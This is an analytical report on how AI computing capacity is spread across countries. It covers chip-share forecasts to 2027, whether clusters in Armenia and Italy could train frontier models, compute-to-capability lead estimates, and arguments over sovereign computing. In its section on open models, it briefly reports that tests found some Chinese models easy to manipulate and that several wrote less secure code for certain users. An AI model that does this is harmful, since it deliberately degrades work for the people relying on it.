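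They will probably not change much. The forecast below assumes that the United States gets 75 per cent of new capacity, midway between its shares in 2025 and early 2026:

| | Share in mid-2026 | Assumed share of new chips | Share at the end of 2027 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 75% | 74% | 65–78% |
| China | 10% | 6% | 7% | 5–12% |
| All others | 18% | 19% | 19% | 15–28% |

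The low end of the range for the United States is based on its share of new chips falling back to 62 per cent, and the high end is based on that share rising to 80 per cent.

China's 6 per cent share is the least certain assumption. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei would then supply 2 or 3 per cent of the world's new capacity at first and less later. The rest of China's share would have to come from licensed sales of Nvidia and AMD chips and from smuggling. If the US government approved many more sales to China, or stopped them, the share could be well outside the central estimate.

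The known projects in smaller countries are too small to change the forecast much. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would hold about 940,000 H100-equivalents, and the seven European Gigafactories would hold 600,000 at their minimum size. Eni and Khazna's Italian campus would add 450,000, and Firebird's licensed chips in Armenia and Kazakhstan would add about 210,000. The total is about 2.2 million, under 2 per cent of the projected total, and most of this capacity will not be ready by the end of 2027.

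Some planned projects will be delayed or never built. Air Street Press found in June 2026 that, of about 2.1 million Grace-Blackwell chips in the projects it tracks, just under 5 per cent were running, 15 per cent were being installed and 80 per cent had only been announced. Its index covers only a fraction of Nvidia's sales, so these percentages do not describe the whole industry, but a forecast based on announcements would overstate the newcomers' shares. The Federal Reserve's chart of planned clusters has this problem because its total for 2030 includes smaller projects (those below the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s) with no completion date. It also omits China's plans for lack of information.

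If Firebird installs all the chips it has a licence for in Armenia, it will have nearly eight times its present capacity there, but its share of the world total will rise only from about 0.05 to 0.09 per cent. The share held by Italy's known machines would fall from 0.06 to 0.05 per cent, even with IT4LIA and Domyn's Colosseum running.

A shortage of electricity in the United States is the most likely cause of a larger shift. If American data centres cannot get grid connections, their owners may send chips to countries with spare power. But to reach a quarter of the world's capacity by the end of 2027, countries other than the United States and China would together need about 27 per cent of all new chips from July 2026 onwards. They received at most 22 per cent in the first half of 2026.

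## Whether more locations make AI capability less concentrated

AI chips can spread to more countries while the ability to build leading models stays where it was. A new data centre may be too small to train one, or a foreign tenant may train a model there and take it back to its own country. The host country can still use its chips to run models built elsewhere.

### Could Hrazdan or Bologna train a leading model?

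Leading developers usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of the article. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about a fifth of 10^26.

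A B200 performs at most 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in dense 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, which is a good result, Firebird's 6,144 chips in Armenia deliver:

6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10^18 operations a second

At that rate, 10^26 operations take 1.8 × 10^7 seconds, or about 210 days. IT4LIA's chips are slightly faster, at 2.5 × 10^15, and 8,000 of them would need about 145 days. The same method gives these times for other models:

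| Training run | Operations | Hrazdan | Bologna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, estimated | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 days | 30 days |
| Limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 210 days | 145 days |
| Claude Fable 5, a guess | 3 × 10^26 | 630 days | 430 days |
| Anthropic's next larger model, a guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | 8.6 years | 5.9 years |

Both guesses come from Vladimir Nesov's comment on the disclosure, posted under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. He noticed that Anthropic wrote "most", so its strongest models may have used more. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve all the times in the table.

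So either machine could train a model of the size that Anthropic was selling in 2026, though probably not its best one. But the calculation assumes that one developer has the whole machine for months. CINECA has to serve hundreds of projects, and the one-fifth of Firebird's chips meant for Armenian users would take almost three years to perform 10^26 operations.

The low figure also matters to governments that want to control AI by watching the largest clusters. backslashN considers it bad news for such plans, because far more clusters could train a capable model than the planners assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that the company has recommended since June that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier threshold (IT之家's *Anthropic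 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Firebird's building could perform that many operations in three weeks.

### Why the final run is a poor guide

A developer trains many models that it never releases. Its researchers test ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at a larger scale and abandon runs that go wrong. The figure of 10^26 operations covers only the model that Anthropic released. A team that needs its only cluster for seven months to train one model has no capacity to test methods first, and if the run fails in the fifth month, the team loses more than four months of work.

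Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity the leading developers had at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it. It warns that these numbers are more tentative than its usual data.

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Somewhat under 2 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta's frontier AI division | Perhaps 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
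| For comparison: Firebird's first building | 14,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the power capacity OpenAI published for its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 implies a similar number. The figures for Google and Meta are little more than guesses, because both companies also use their chips to select content and advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to customers.

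With 1.7 million H100s, OpenAI could do 10^26 operations in under two days. A final run of that size would take about half a per cent of its annual capacity. The rest goes to experiments, other models and serving users. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training, the first stage of training, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. Over the same period, post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and its developer rewards the successful attempts.

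Kaplan's article gives an idea of how much this later stage can add. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. This could be somewhat encouraging for a small country's developers, because they can download a pre-trained model and put all their computing into the second stage. They would still need large numbers of realistic tasks, which the leading developers buy or build at great expense.

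Better algorithms can replace some computing, and McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to them. But many of these improvements are hard to find on a small machine. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that a technique may help little or not at all in a small run but a great deal in a large one. In his invented example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as an older one at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25, so a team that could run only the small test might well discard it.

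Research now uses many chips too. Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at once, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), and by the company's own measure Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development from August. A newcomer would have to do more of this work with people, and experienced people are scarce. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. At the end of 2025 it had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, Qian writes, but its models were good enough to worry American competitors.

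RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a single training run less than a whole AI industry. One good model from Bologna or Hrazdan would likewise be weak evidence that Italy or Armenia had caught up in AI.

The leading developers are also likely to take a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the running capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start at 20 per cent and quadruple their computing every year while the world's stock triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration and expects the companies' growth to slow as they run short of chips to buy. Even so, chips could spread to many more countries in those years and still be rented by the same two companies.

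### Large models from outside the United States and China

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American developer, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's ranking of models. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the computing used to train the models in Epoch AI's database for each year to August 2026, and found that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. He could count only models with a published or estimated figure, and where a model had developers in several countries, he split its computing equally among those countries.

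The database assigns a model to its developer's country, which may not be where the chips were. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of 2023, on up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud. Domyn, in Milan, used Nvidia's cloud for its largest model. By contrast, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the open model Apertus, released in 2025, in Switzerland, on the centre's machine in Lugano. Training the larger version took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of 10^26.

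Mistral, in Paris, has come further than any of these. In October 2026 it released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that anyone can download, according to The Next Web. Its Bruno cluster in France could do 10^26 operations in about 84 days, so it is big enough to have trained the model there.

Mistral had its team before it had its cluster. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and when the company released its first model in 2023, it thanked both CoreWeave and the operators of the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. Leonardo helped a few experienced people in neighbouring France get started, though it did not make Italy a leading AI country. That help is probably the best argument for a public machine like IT4LIA.

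### How much capability extra computing buys

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an attempt by the Institute for Progress to convert the American lead in computing power into a lead in time. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute then subtracts about 6.5 months for distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from someone else's. The estimate concerns Chinese companies that do this without permission, though many developers do it with permission, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out.

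That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven months that Epoch AI has measured. The match gives the estimate only limited support, because the evidence on distillation is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with a single model, R1. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured gap because American developers often wait months before releasing a new model. It also argues that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months from being second, since they can buy the same training data later and more cheaply and already know which techniques work.

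Even the ratio of 16 is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing at nine to one. The lower ratio shortens the estimated lead by only about three months, because the lead depends on how many times the computing doubles. A sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings and corresponds to a lead of about 13 months, or 3.25 months per doubling. A nine-fold advantage is about 3.2 doublings, which gives a lead of about ten months.

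Applying the same rule to Firebird's first building and OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 gives:

1,700,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 121, or 6.9 doublings

6.9 × 3.25 ≈ 22 months

IT4LIA would be about 21 months behind. This estimate applies the rule well beyond the range for which the institute worked it out, and it assumes that a newcomer has staff and data as good as OpenAI's. A real newcomer without outside help would probably be further behind. OpenAI has also been quadrupling its computing power every year, which is two doublings, so a cluster that did not grow would fall another six or seven months behind each year.

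Capability is therefore less concentrated than chips. A developer with less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's computing power might be two years behind, and how much that matters depends on the work. A ministry can probably translate documents or search its archives with a model that far behind, but a security agency needs a more capable one to find flaws in its software before attackers do.

Several developments could lengthen America's lead over China. Parrack argues that as AI systems improve, extra chips increasingly amount to extra researchers and workers, so a country with nine times the computing power could do more research and also use more AI in its economy. American developers have also begun to block distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the amount of data that copiers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find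 ways around this. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Anthropic believes a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops distillation, but the company would profit from weaker competitors.

Small countries would be affected too, because many of the models they can download are Chinese, and those models will improve more slowly if Chinese developers learn less from American ones.

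For most countries, using a large machine for science is more realistic than competing with OpenAI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) draws on records of more than five million AI papers from 2000 to 2024, and about 228,000 papers whose acknowledgements mention a supercomputer. In biochemistry and related fields, 5 per cent of the papers that used both AI and a supercomputer were among the most-cited 1 per cent of all papers, five times the share expected by chance. In most other fields the share was above 2 per cent. Papers that used both were also more likely to introduce a new term that later papers took up. After allowing for the authors' institutions and earlier citations, the estimated probability was about 16 per cent for these papers and about 5 per cent for papers that used neither.

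The study does not show that the machines caused the discoveries. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that more able researchers and richer institutions may have adopted these tools first. Supercomputing centres also choose among applicants, so computing time tends to go to strong projects. The search of the acknowledgements missed about a third of the papers that used a supercomputer, and the group of papers that combined supercomputing with AI is small, so the results for that group are less precise. CINECA could produce better evidence by comparing applicants who narrowly qualified for computing time with those who narrowly missed it.

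Bianchini and colleagues also found that countries with more supercomputing capacity publish more breakthroughs. This is weaker evidence, because they counted papers without adjusting for country size, and large countries have more scientists as well as more computers. Only about 1 per cent of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged a supercomputer, so most AI research can evidently be done on smaller machines.

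### What local chips secure when the models are foreign

Most of the new sites will spend much of their time on inference, using models from other countries, and users can lose access to such models quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with American export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

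Even a hall full of B200s would not have helped a customer during those 19 days, because Anthropic does not let its customers download Claude. Local chips help only if the operator also has a copy of the model, which is easy to get for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each need about 1,000 gigabytes, and a server with eight B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes of memory. One server could therefore hold a model as large as Mistral's Large 4 and serve many users at once. The fifth of Firebird's chips set aside for Armenian users would fill about 150 such servers.

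| What happens | Closed model over the internet | Closed model on local chips | Open model on local chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or its government withdraws the model | Access ends | Access probably ends | Keeps running |
| The connection abroad fails | Access ends | May keep running | Keeps running |
| Washington refuses replacement chips | Little direct effect | Capacity shrinks over the years | Capacity shrinks over the years |
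| A much better model appears | Available if the developer sells it there | Available if the developer agrees to host it | Available only if someone publishes it |

The middle column describes what OpenAI could offer from Abu Dhabi. Such a service can reduce delays and keep data in the country, but the developer still controls the model.

An open model on local chips is the most secure of these arrangements, but it has drawbacks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as the global default for developers who want to run a model themselves. The companies that make them are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. Independent tests found the models easier to manipulate than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A country that uses Chinese models to escape American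 control may therefore take on other risks, which its own specialists would have to test for.

Even so, open models have spread quickly. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2 per cent of use at the end of 2024 to 30 per cent over the course of 2025. These figures cover only customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, although *AI innovation* describes them as shares of global AI use.

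The supply of new open models is not guaranteed either. Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models, according to The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*. Nobody can take back a model that users have already downloaded, but it will gradually fall behind newer ones. A small country may benefit as much from Mistral continuing to publish its models as from IT4LIA opening on time.

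### The debate over sovereign computing

Nvidia and the host governments argue that a country needs computing capacity of its own. Jensen Huang told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. His company sells the equipment, but others with no stake in those sales make the same case. Local machines can be used to train specialists, give a government something to bargain with and protect its access to computing if a foreign supplier cuts it off.

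The argument about skills is partly right. Armenia needed over a year to get 64 H100s running, and a few years later Firebird built a much larger site there in about six months. CINECA's staff learnt enough from running public machines to run Eni's as well. But training a model takes different skills from operating a data centre, and people can learn those skills on rented chips, as Domyn's staff did. A free public machine makes the most difference to students and small firms that could not afford to rent chips, but a data centre full of foreign tenants does little for them.

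Bargaining power is harder to judge. A host normally gains influence over an investor once the investor has paid for a building it cannot move. With AI data centres, that influence lasts only until the host needs new chips, as in the Emirates. Armenia probably had its best chance to ask for more than a fifth of the capacity before Firebird chose Hrazdan, although Armenia had little else to offer at the time.

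Critics reply that buying American chips increases the dependence it is meant to reduce. Some Americans recommend exporting AI for this reason. The American Conservative urges Washington to spread its technology so widely that the rest of the world "gets hooked", and the Manhattan Institute wants other countries to build on American technology. The more software, staff and contracts a country builds around Nvidia's chips, the more it will cost to change supplier.

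The best answer to the critics is that a country without chips depends on foreigners even more. It has to rent computing or buy access to models, and a supplier can end either within a day. If the United States blocked new chips, the installed ones would at least give the country time to negotiate or find another supplier. This is true of a machine the country controls, like IT4LIA, but less certain at Hrazdan, where an American company operates the chips and could come under pressure to cut off a customer.

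Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, takes a third position, that middle powers should pool their resources or align with a stronger partner. Pooling makes sense because the leading developers are so large. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months of progress, eight countries that combined equally powerful machines would gain three doublings, or about ten months. They would also have more to offer in negotiations with Washington than any of them has alone.

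Joint projects are slow, as the delays to IT4LIA and the Gigafactory tender show. A joint project that takes a year longer to organise than a national one has lost its ten-month advantage before it starts. The partners would also have to agree on who may use the machine and which country hosts it. Splitting the chips across eight sites would make them much less useful for a single training run.

Aligning with the United States is a faster way to get chips. The Emirates gave up Huawei, promised to invest in the United States and received more chips than any European country could have bought for a public project. But the United States can change the terms, as G42 may find when its exemption runs out in April 2027. Italy and France have less to fear from Washington than the Emirates do, so they have less reason to make such large concessions for its approval.

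Pooling existing machines avoids the delay of building new ones. Domyn's consortium can use up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for its 24-language model. If the model is good and the consortium publishes it, countries without an AI Factory can run it on a few servers. But a 2.5 per cent share means European governments have pooled very little of the computing capacity they own.
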